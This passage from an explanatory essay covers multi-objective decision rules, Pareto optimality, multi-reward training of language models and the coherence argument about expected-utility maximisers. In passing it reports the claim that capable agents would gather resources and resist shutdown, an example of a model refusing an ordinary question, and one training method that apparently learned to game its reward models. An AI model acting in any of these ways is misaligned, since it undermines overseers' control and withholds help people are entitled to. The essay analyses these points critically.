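|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | 1 | 10 |
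| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Safe | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9w | 1 | 10 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With a weighted sum, Fast beats Middle whenever w is above 4/9, and Safe beats Middle whenever w is below 5/9. No weight therefore makes Middle the best choice, even though no other option dominates it. Middle is best under both of the other rules, which favour balanced scores.

Some rules can select a dominated option. A rule never does so if it is *strictly increasing*, meaning that raising one score and leaving the others alone always raises the total. A weighted sum is strictly increasing if every weight is positive, and so is the product if every score is positive. The worst-criterion rule is not strictly increasing. Under it, a route with a speed of 5 and a safety score of 9 would only tie with Middle, so the courier would need a second rule to break the tie.

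The rules also respond differently to a change of scale. Adding 20 to every speed score does not change the order of the weighted sums, but the products become 30 for Fast, 125 for Middle and 210 for Safe, which puts Safe first. Multiplying every speed score by 10 keeps the products in the same order, but makes Safe the best route under the worst-criterion rule, with 10 against 5 for Middle. This rescaling can also change which route has the highest weighted sum, as it did with the vans, unless the courier gives speed a tenth of its old weight relative to safety.

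### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

If the courier tosses a coin to choose between Fast and Safe, she averages 5.5 on both criteria, against 5 for Middle. Whether the worst-criterion rule favours the toss depends on when she applies it. If she applies it to the averages, the toss scores 5.5 and Middle scores 5. If she applies it to each delivery and then averages, the toss scores 1, because Fast and Safe each score 1 on their worst criterion, and Middle still scores 5.

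The product gives the same reversal. The toss scores 30.25 against 25 when she averages each criterion first, but 10 against 25 when she scores each delivery first and then averages. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies expected scalarised return, the average of scores given to whole runs. This measure suits a customer with one fragile parcel, who gains nothing from the safety of other people's deliveries. A firm that makes thousands of deliveries may care only about its yearly totals, which it can roughly predict from its average result on each criterion. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality from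 average returns to whole distributions of returns, and gives autonomous driving as a case where the distribution matters.

The best choice also depends on how much counts as one outcome. If the courier makes two rounds a day and the rule applies to the day's totals, she can take Fast once and Safe once for a guaranteed 11 points on each criterion. This beats taking Middle twice, which gives 10 on each. If she tosses a coin for each round instead, she will take the same route twice on half her days and total only 2 points on one criterion. To alternate, she has to remember which route she took in the morning. For the same reason, the method Peng and colleagues propose keeps track of the time and the rewards so far.

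### Why an undominated option has suitable weights

Once we count random mixtures as options, every option that nothing dominates is best for some weights. The argument is geometric:

1. Plot each option as a point, with speed on one axis and safety on the other. Mixing two options gives every point on the line between them, so the options and all their mixtures form a region with no dents. Mathematicians call such a region *convex*.
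2. Pick an option x that no mixture dominates, and mark the region of points that are better than x on both criteria. This region is also convex, and no mixture falls inside it.
3. Two convex regions that don't overlap have a straight line between them. With more than two criteria, the line becomes a plane or *hyperplane*, so this is known as the separating-hyperplane theorem.
4. The line runs through x, and its slope gives an exchange rate between speed and safety. If the weights match that rate, every point on the line has the same weighted sum as x, and no mixture has a higher one.

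The argument doesn't apply to Middle, because the coin toss is better on both criteria. Cheng and Börgers prove the result from the other direction, starting with an option that is never best and constructing a mixture that dominates it. In the courier's case, Fast beats Middle by 9w − 4 points and Safe beats it by 5 − 9w, where a negative number means a loss. These add up to 1, so an even mixture of Fast and Safe beats Middle by half a point at every weight w.

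Raising Middle's scores shows what happens near the boundary:

| Middle's speed and safety | Comparison with mixtures | Weights at which Middle is best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | The coin toss dominates it | None |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | The coin toss equals it | Only w = 0.5, where it ties with Fast and Safe |
| 6 and 6 | No mixture dominates or equals it | 4/9 to 5/9 |

Cheng and Börgers prove that, with a finite number of options, an option is best for some set of positive weights exactly when no mixture of options dominates it. They also prove that it is the only best option for some weights exactly when no mixture of the others dominates or equals it. If weights of zero are allowed, a dominated option can tie for best. The complete class theorem in statistics applies the same geometry to uncertainty, with probabilities of states in place of weights on criteria.

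### Can weights reach every good policy?

Papers on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from several rewards at once, appear to contradict each other on whether linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, state that no linear weighting favours solutions in the front's concave parts, or dents. But Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report a proof that linear weights can reach any point on the front, and credit it to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

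The two claims are about different sets of policies. If the agent may not randomise, Middle is on the Pareto front, but it lies in a dent between Fast and Safe, so no weights select it. Allowing randomisation adds mixtures that fill the dent, and Middle drops off the front because the coin toss dominates it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines whether suitable weights or some other scoring rule can find every Pareto-optimal policy in a given class.

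A designer who uses linear weights can ignore any policy that no weighting makes best. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every possible weighting. For the courier, the Fast and Safe routes are enough to form such a set. But if her employer uses the worst-criterion rule and she isn't allowed to choose between routes by coin toss, a designer who kept only those two would have discarded the route the employer wants.

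Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on a version of a standard problem called Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine seeks valuable treasure but loses a point for every step, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. The Pareto front has ten solutions and is concave throughout. They trained a learner with 11 different weightings and averaged the results over ten trials:

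| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The Chebyshev rule weights each option's shortfall from the best score on each criterion, then selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Pareto Q-learning keeps many undominated solutions at once and needs no weights. *Hypervolume* is the amount of the space of possible scores that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed poor score. Linear weights found only the two extreme solutions but still reached 97 per cent of the true hypervolume, so a set of solutions can have a high hypervolume even when many are missing.

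How much the missing solutions matter depends on whether the submarine can choose its destination at random. One missing solution has a discounted return of 6.78 in treasure and −7.46 in steps. The two extremes return 1 and −1 for the nearest treasure, and 18.61 and −8.64 for the farthest. A submarine that went to the farthest treasure on about 85 per cent of trips and the nearest on the rest would have the same average return in steps as the missing solution, but would average about 15.9 in treasure. The missing solution is therefore a poor choice if only averages matter, but it might suit someone who has only one trip and can't accept either extreme.

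### Ties and training failures

Even when an agent may randomise, the right weights may not lead it to the policy the designer wants. No weight makes tossing a coin between Fast and Safe score higher than both. At w = 0.5, Fast, Safe and every mixture of them score 5.5, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum has no reason to prefer the coin toss to always taking Fast. At w = 0.51 it always takes Fast, and at w = 0.49 it always takes Safe.

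*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how weights can still help to maximise the worst average return. The method finds the highest weighted score for each weighting, then chooses the weighting where that score is lowest. The courier's highest score is the larger of 1 + 9w and 10 − 9w. Its minimum is 5.5, at w = 0.5, which is also the highest worst average return that any mixture can achieve. The calculation gives this target, but the courier still has to work out which of the tied mixtures achieves it.

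With more criteria, she may need to mix more policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for K criteria and any strictly increasing rule applied to the averages, some optimal policy mixes at most K policies that don't randomise.

Training can also miss a policy even when suitable weights for it exist. Shah and Jeewa found that their learners often discovered solutions early and then lost them. The Chebyshev rule's advantage in the concave problem didn't carry over to a second environment, which had three criteria and an unknown front. There, the learners found 12 solutions with linear weights and 9 with the Chebyshev rule, with no overlap between the two sets.

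Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in how a program learns. After each action, the learner estimates how much better or worse the action did than expected on each criterion. Most methods combine these estimates into a weighted sum before they update the policy. With equal weights, an action that did 1 point better than expected on speed and 1 point worse on safety gets a sum of zero, so the learner changes nothing. In simulated robot control tasks, the updates for different criteria pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, and combining the estimates early removed 60 to 65 per cent of their total size.

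Some of this cancellation is harmless. At equal weights, an action that gains 1 point of speed and loses 1 point of safety isn't an improvement, so there's nothing to learn from it. But Ambadkar and colleagues found broader fronts when they limited the size of each criterion's update separately, applied the weights afterwards and added a term that encouraged different behaviour for different weights. They still used linear weights, so training seems to explain at least part of what earlier methods missed.

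### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate ask when a designer can replace a rule for several criteria with one Markov reward. Their standard is strict, since the single reward must put all policies in the same order as the original rule. They prove that if any Markov reward does this, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. They then apply the result to four other rules, all based on average returns:

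| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the most important criterion, using the next one only to break ties | Any two criteria that distinguish between policies rank them all identically or in exactly opposite orders |
| Worst-criterion | By the criterion with the lowest return | The same criterion is lowest for every policy |
| Threshold | By how many criteria reach their required level | No required level separates one policy from another |
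| Constraint | By the second criterion if the first reaches its required level; otherwise by the first | All policies meet the requirement, none does, or both criteria rank policies identically |

The coin toss shows why the last three rules fail in the courier's case. A single reward values the toss halfway between Fast and Safe, so it can't rank the toss above both, but each of the three rules can. The worst-criterion rule gives the toss 5.5 and each route 1. If the threshold rule requires an average of at least 5 on each criterion, the toss meets both requirements, while Fast and Safe each meet only one. If the constraint rule requires an average safety of at least 5 and then favours speed, the toss wins because Fast isn't safe enough and Safe is slower.

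A weighted sum also cannot reproduce the lexicographic rule, in which safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, but for a different reason. With weights of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on speed, the sum ranks the four routes correctly. But if the courier takes Fast with probability 0.667 and Safe otherwise, her average safety is 3.997 and her average speed is 7.003. Detour is slightly safer, at 4, so it should rank higher, but the weighted sum scores the mixture 4.03 and Detour 4. A smaller weight on speed would fix this comparison but not one with a mixture whose safety is even closer to 4. A weight of zero would no longer break ties.

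A designer can still make Middle optimal by rewarding only that route, but the other three routes then count as equally bad. The theorem also applies only to rules that depend on the average of each criterion. If the employer applies the worst-criterion rule to each delivery and then averages the results, a single reward of 1 for Fast, 5 for Middle, 1 for Safe and 4 for Detour expresses the rule exactly. For rules that no single reward can express, Skalse and Abate suggest learning algorithms that work with several rewards.

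### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining the preferences of different people. As Skalse and Abate set it out, there is a finite set of outcomes, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each person has a utility function over the outcomes.
- The group has a utility function too.
- If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility.

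The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a possible constant. The third assumption means that the group's expected utility depends only on the expected utilities of its members. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the group's expected utility must average in the same way. A rule that preserves averages for every possible lottery has to be linear.

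If we replace people with criteria and outcomes with whole runs in Harsanyi's theorem, we get the result of Skalse and Abate. This substitution alone does not prove their result, however, because a decision process may allow infinitely many runs and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them. Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under those conditions.

Anyone who rejects the weighted sum must reject one of the assumptions. A parent with one toy and two children might prefer to toss a coin because it seems fairer than giving the toy to either child outright. If the parent is indifferent between the children, expected utility gives the toss the same value as either gift, so preferring the toss violates the assumption that the group has a utility function of this kind. The worst-criterion rule violates the same assumption when applied to averages. If the courier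 instead applies the rule to each delivery and then averages the scores, she maximises an expected utility but violates the third assumption. She values a certain 5.5 on both criteria at 5.5 and her coin toss at 1, although the average speed and average safety are the same in both.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. As stated, it even allows negative weights, though also requiring the group to prefer whatever everyone prefers rules them out. The theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, which uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. Harsanyi uses preferences over lotteries, which also measure how large the differences between options are for each person. But these preferences don't determine whether a gain of 1 for one person matters as much as a gain of 1 for another, so whoever chooses the weights has to decide that.

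### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the computer scientists Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise a *scalar* reward, a single number at each step. They held that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that methods designed for several objectives solve special cases.

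Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar case is the special one, because a list of rewards can have just one item. That is mathematically true, but an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between options. If it scores whole runs and maximises the average score, a single reward can represent its goal, provided the reward can depend on the run's history. For example, the employer could pay the courier each evening according to the lower of her two totals for the day. The reply is stronger for rules applied to averages, because no scalar reward, however much history it depends on, can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results.

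Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping the criteria separate helps an agent adapt when its goals change. With a weight of 0.8 on speed, Fast scores 8.2 and Safe scores 2.8. If the employer later reduces the weight to 0.2, a courier who recorded speed and safety separately can immediately see that Safe is now better. A courier who recorded only the combined scores can't calculate the new scores, because many different pairs of speed and safety also give 8.2. This argument doesn't depend on what a scalar reward can express, and it applies even when each employer uses a weighted sum.

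Their evidence from biology is less decisive. Animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and they must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating. Vamplew and colleagues infer that no single reward signal could combine such drives. But a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state and penalise an untreated injury far more heavily than a missed meal. An animal with separate signals in its body may still compare its options on a common measure when it chooses. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. They argue that developers should not use one even if it could produce general intelligence, because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

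### Training language models on several rewards

People want several things from a language model's answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often train models to give answers that people prefer, usually by fitting a single reward to people's comparisons between pairs of answers. They commonly discard pairs that people consider incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people mark pairs as incomparable and inferring several rewards from their responses.

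Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used a method called MAESTRO to train one model to follow whatever weights the user writes in the prompt, such as 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. MAESTRO rewards each answer with the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. A fixed mix of weights that worked well for one pair of criteria worked badly for another, so the method also shifts the weights used in training prompts towards those the model currently handles worst.

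They compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all using the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2. The table gives the training cost for one dataset with two criteria, harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | How it handles different weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Trains a separate model for each of 11 weightings | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | Trains one model per criterion and averages their parameters | 18.53 |
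| Bone Soups | Trains models on skewed weights and merges them | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Puts target scores in the prompt | 20.12 |
| Panacea | Builds the weights into the model's layers | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Puts the weights in the prompt | 8.95 |

Each of the 11 MORLHF models took about 9.3 hours, so MAESTRO saves little if a developer needs only one weighting. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of criteria for which Lee and colleagues report it, though its front on humour and helpfulness was only comparable to that of Bone Soups. It also stayed ahead when they rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that had not been used in training. Rewards-in-Context did much worse on that test, which suggests that it had learned to get high scores from the particular models that scored its training answers.

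In one example, the model was asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. When helpfulness has zero weight, a helpful answer scores no higher than an equally harmless refusal, so the refusal could tie for best despite being dominated. Even a small positive weight on helpfulness would break such a tie.

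If two models have the same average score on each criterion, they get the same weighted sum, even if one gives everyone a careful answer and the other helps half its users fully and refuses the rest. A developer who cares about the difference has to score individual answers with a non-linear rule or check how scores vary between users.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, trained language models to answer correctly while making fewer calls to tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The first stage of their method, ParetoPO, uses a weighted sum of the rewards for these two goals and increases the learning signal when the model extends the Pareto front found so far. In the second stage, the model attempts each question several times, and ParetoPO ranks the attempts by dominance, with undominated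 attempts first. The weights only affect the order within each rank.

Suppose one attempt is correct with one tool call, another is correct with three, and a third is wrong with one. The first dominates the other two, which don't dominate each other, so those two share the second rank and the weights determine which gets more credit. Ranking by dominance reduces the influence of the weights but doesn't remove it.

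These are the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | What training rewarded | Correct answers | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-GRPO | Accuracy | 77.8% | 2.1 |
| OTC-GRPO | Accuracy and efficiency | 74.0% | 1.3 |
| MO-GRPO | Accuracy and efficiency, weighted differently | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| ParetoPO | Accuracy and efficiency, with ranking by dominance | 80.0% | 0.9 |

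ParetoPO did better than the other methods on both criteria. It beat even ToRL-GRPO on accuracy, although ToRL-GRPO was trained for accuracy alone. ToRL-GRPO's training therefore failed to find the most accurate policy available to the model. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary tool calls add noise and make it harder to learn which steps helped. The result is good evidence that ParetoPO trains these models better, but it doesn't show that linear weights were the main obstacle. When Li and colleagues kept the ranking stage but replaced the changing weights with fixed ones, accuracy fell only from 80.0 to 79.1 per cent.

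The weights mattered more at the extremes. With 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on efficiency, ParetoPO produced the results in the table. With 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on efficiency, the model averaged only 0.6 tool calls, but its accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent. Each model may be the best available for its weights, so a developer has to decide how many correct answers a saved tool call is worth before calling either one suboptimal.

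## The argument that capable agents avoid dominated choices

Some writers on AI think we can predict how capable AI systems will choose without knowing what those systems will want. Their reasoning, often called the coherence argument, goes like this:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none.
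2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

Supporters of the argument often add that such an agent will probably gather resources and resist being shut down, because both help with many goals. That conclusion requires some limit on what the utility function can contain, since any behaviour maximises some utility function.

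Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, put forward an early version in 2007 and developed it in 2008. He expected self-improving systems to get rid of their "vulnerabilities", patterns of choice that use up resources for no benefit, and he claimed that a system without vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. His example is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the argument its best-known form in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility, but according to a note in the article, its own examples are only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist.

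Philosophers had long used similar examples to argue that rationality requires certain preferences. The prediction that capable agents will have these preferences is a further claim. A person with circular preferences about pizza may be irrational in that respect and still be a chess grandmaster.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a professor and a corrupt dean in 1955. The three possible contracts are a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

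She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less.

This works only if she never looks ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance. She can work out that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her holding A and $60 poorer. She would rather pay $20 and keep C, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second, which gets her a contract she prefers to A at a price she is happy to pay.

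Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. Adapted to the dean, who again announces everything in advance, the new version goes like this:

- The professor can pay $20 to have contract A confirmed, which ends the negotiation.
- If she declines, she can have B for nothing, which also ends it.
- If she declines again, she can have C for nothing.
- If she declines all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing.

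She would take C at the last offer because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less $20. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for free. If adding a penny to every option would not change her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1 million.

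One assumption of the argument is that whenever she prefers one thing to another, she would pay at least a small amount to get it, so she can't avoid the loss by never paying. Another is that at each step she considers only what she can still get. A *resolute* agent, who makes a plan and sticks to it, could decide at the start to decline all three offers and lose nothing.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness is not a rational way for an agent with cyclic preferences to avoid dominated choices. But a prediction about machines also depends on whether an engineer could build a system that carries out its plans without reconsidering them, and cyclic preferences don't seem to prevent that.

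### Robert's hospital budget

Yudkowsky's hospital example has no cycle and no exploiter. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend. He wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally, and doesn't care about money for its own sake. The Arbital article lists three of his options:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | About $33,000 |
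| Liver transplant for a boy called Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 on average | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant but turns down the dialysis machine. He could cancel the transplant, buy the machine, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. To avoid every choice that could be improved in this way, he has to act as if a life had a single price, buying whatever saves lives for less than that price and rejecting whatever costs more per life.

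The price might be $500,000, but with only these three options, any price between about $33,000 and $1 million fits his choices equally well. Robert may never think of a price. In the experiment Yudkowsky took the story from, most people were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

Large, indivisible options complicate the rule. If Robert has $4 million left, he can't afford to save 15 lives for $5 million, at about $333,000 each. He may have to save 8 lives for $4 million, at the worse rate of $500,000 each.

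Yudkowsky stipulates Robert's objective, and the single price follows from it. Any two budgets can be ranked by how many lives they save, so Robert's preferences are complete from the start. The example shows how someone with such an objective must spend, but gives no reason to expect an agent to have one.

Yudkowsky then drops the assumption that every life counts equally, and switches to fruit to make the sums less distracting. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded. No fixed exchange rate explains her trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

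He also claims the converse, that if no fixed rates explain someone's trades, some rearrangement would give them more fruit. This can fail when the options are few and indivisible. The courier's Middle route is undominated if she can't toss a coin, yet no weights make it best. A utility function that favours balance can still explain her choosing it, so the example is a problem only for fixed rates.

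### What the theorems prove

The first premise needs a theorem that starts from the avoidance of dominated strategies and ends with expected utility. The theorems that people cite for it prove other things:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
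| Savage | Preferences that meet his axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences themselves | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another set of conditions under which preferences fit expected utility | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose whatever happens | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
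| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences or losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences over results |

Savage's first axiom is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it can compare every pair of options, and transitive. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that completeness usually worries people more than transitivity, and that Savage advised against systems that allow partial orderings. Two of his other axioms are equivalent to dominance conditions when each option has finitely many possible outcomes. His theorem therefore assumes a kind of dominance and doesn't derive the remaining axioms from it.

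In Arbital's simple example of a Dutch book, someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. A stranger offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands. Correcting their beliefs to 50 per cent each would solve the problem, but the professor knows exactly what the dean will offer and has no faulty belief to correct.

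The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the first premise. Suppose each of the courier's routes has a score for when the bridge is open and a score for when it is shut. If no other route or mixture of routes does at least as well in both cases and better in one, then the route she chooses is the best choice for some probability that the bridge is open.

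But the theorem requires a score for every combination of route and bridge. A courier who can't say whether a fast, risky delivery is better than a slow, safe one has no single score for each combination, so the theorem can't show that she ought to have one. Omohundro's derivation has the same gap, because it assumes that preferences without cycles rank every option.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that this is largely a quarrel over the word "theorem". Every theorem has conditions, and people often leave some out when they state it in plain English. Defenders can also prove a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every possible swap, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to agree. Suppose also that no loop of swaps makes a profit for the other side. Then if the agent would pay 2 pennies to go from X to Y and 3 to go from Y to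 Z, it must demand at least 5 pennies to go from Z back to X. If it demanded only 4, someone could take it round the loop and keep a penny.

That theorem is about avoiding losses, but it assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, which is again the completeness assumption. Both sides accept that none of the cited theorems shows that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer. They still dispute how misleading it was to leave the assumption out. The omission matters because several critics of the coherence argument reject completeness.

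### Money pumps for each condition

Gustafsson tries to replace the missing theorem with a separate money pump for each of the four conditions. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if his pump against incomplete preferences fails, the other three lose their support.

Transitivity is harder to justify than the dean example suggests, because preferences can violate it without forming a cycle. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three, although transitivity would require her to be indifferent. The dean can't charge her for every swap, because she has a strict preference in only one of the three comparisons.

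In 2010, Gustafsson proposed turning such preferences into a cycle by using gambles. Here the number of lumps depends on where a roulette wheel stops:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 2 lumps | 1 lump |
| Second | 2 lumps | 1 lump | 3 lumps |
| Third | 1 lump | 3 lumps | 2 lumps |

The second gamble is as good as the first on red and blue, and better on green. In the same way, the third beats the second on blue, and the first beats the third on red. If she prefers gambles that are never worse and sometimes better, her strict preferences form a cycle that the dean can exploit.

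In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) accepts the reasoning but shows that it doesn't cover every case. If the agent is certain that the wheel won't stop on red, she has no reason to prefer the first gamble to the third, and the cycle breaks. Her tastes might also depend on the event that settles the gamble. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three mountains who doesn't know how fit he will be next year. He will find them all equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will prefer one to another only if he is moderately fit, and one strict preference isn't enough to make a cycle.

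Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses a version of Allais's problem. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and heads means winning nothing.

Suppose a switch starts at "$1 million" and its other setting is "90 per cent chance of $5 million". Before the coin toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back.

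She could avoid this by looking ahead, since she would not buy a setting she knows she will reverse. But she still loses money if the setup changes slightly. Suppose the switch starts at the gamble, she can move it for free after the toss, and beforehand she can pay a penny to lock it. She knows that if it's unlocked and the coin lands tails, she will move it to the certain million. Leaving it unlocked therefore gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, while locking it gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, which she prefers. So she pays the penny, although she could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone. As with the professor, a resolute agent would avoid this loss.

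Arbital recommends deciding whether the next $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If it would, the $5 million gamble is better in both choices; otherwise, the $1 million option is.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might consider one outcome so terrible that it would pay a penny to remove any chance of it, however small. This looks excessive, but each payment removes some risk, so the agent never suffers a certain loss.

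A capable system might well have preferences that violate continuity, for instance if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would still not be easy to exploit. If a stranger demanded £100 to prevent such a disaster, the system could consider whether spending the £100 another way was more likely to prevent it. Some mathematical models of choice do not assume continuity, but they allow fewer predictions about what an agent will do.

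### The agent that refuses to play

Even with a complete ranking of outcomes, avoiding dominated strategies doesn't always imply maximizing expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample. A player can pass or pick any whole number. She loses if she picks one hidden number and wins if she picks any other. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing.

Passing is undominated, because any number she might have picked could have been the hidden one, in which case passing would have been better. But passing can't maximise expected utility, whatever she believes and however terrible it is to lose. Suppose winning is worth 1, passing 0 and losing −1,000,000. Picking a number then has higher expected utility than passing if she gives that number less than a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the hidden one. Her probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so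 at most 1,000,001 numbers can be at least that likely, which leaves infinitely many she could pick.

The counterexample depends on having infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten and she thought them equally likely, passing would maximise expected utility whenever losing was more than nine times as bad as winning was good. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for all games with a fixed limit on their length.

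One objection to the post was that a player who turns down every good bet just because she might lose is doing something wrong, even if no other strategy dominates hers. That seems right, but it also counts against the first premise. If such extreme caution isn't dominated, anyone who wants to call it a mistake needs a stronger standard than avoiding dominated strategies. Simply requiring her to maximise expected utility would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

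### When expected utility fails to notice an improvement

A 2026 result addresses the converse question of whether an agent that maximises expected utility (EU) will always avoid dominated options. In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, Shuo Li presents joint work with Jingni Yang showing that under Savage's axioms it may not, because a dominated option can have the same expected utility as one that is better throughout an event of positive probability.

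Suppose a lottery draws a positive whole number, with every number equally likely. Each number must have probability 0, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, yet some number is certain to be drawn. One ticket pays $100 whatever happens. Another pays $100 plus 1/n dollars if the number n is drawn, so it pays $101 for 1, $100.50 for 2, and so on. The second ticket pays more whichever number is drawn.

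Now calculate how much more the second ticket is worth, taking utility to equal dollars:

1. The first thousand numbers have a combined probability of 0, so the extra money they bring adds nothing to the average.
2. For every later number, the extra is less than a tenth of a cent, so the average gain is less than a tenth of a cent.
3. The same reasoning works with the first million numbers, or the first trillion. The average gain is therefore smaller than any positive amount, which means that it is 0.

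The two tickets have the same expected utility, so an agent that goes only by expected utility is indifferent between them.

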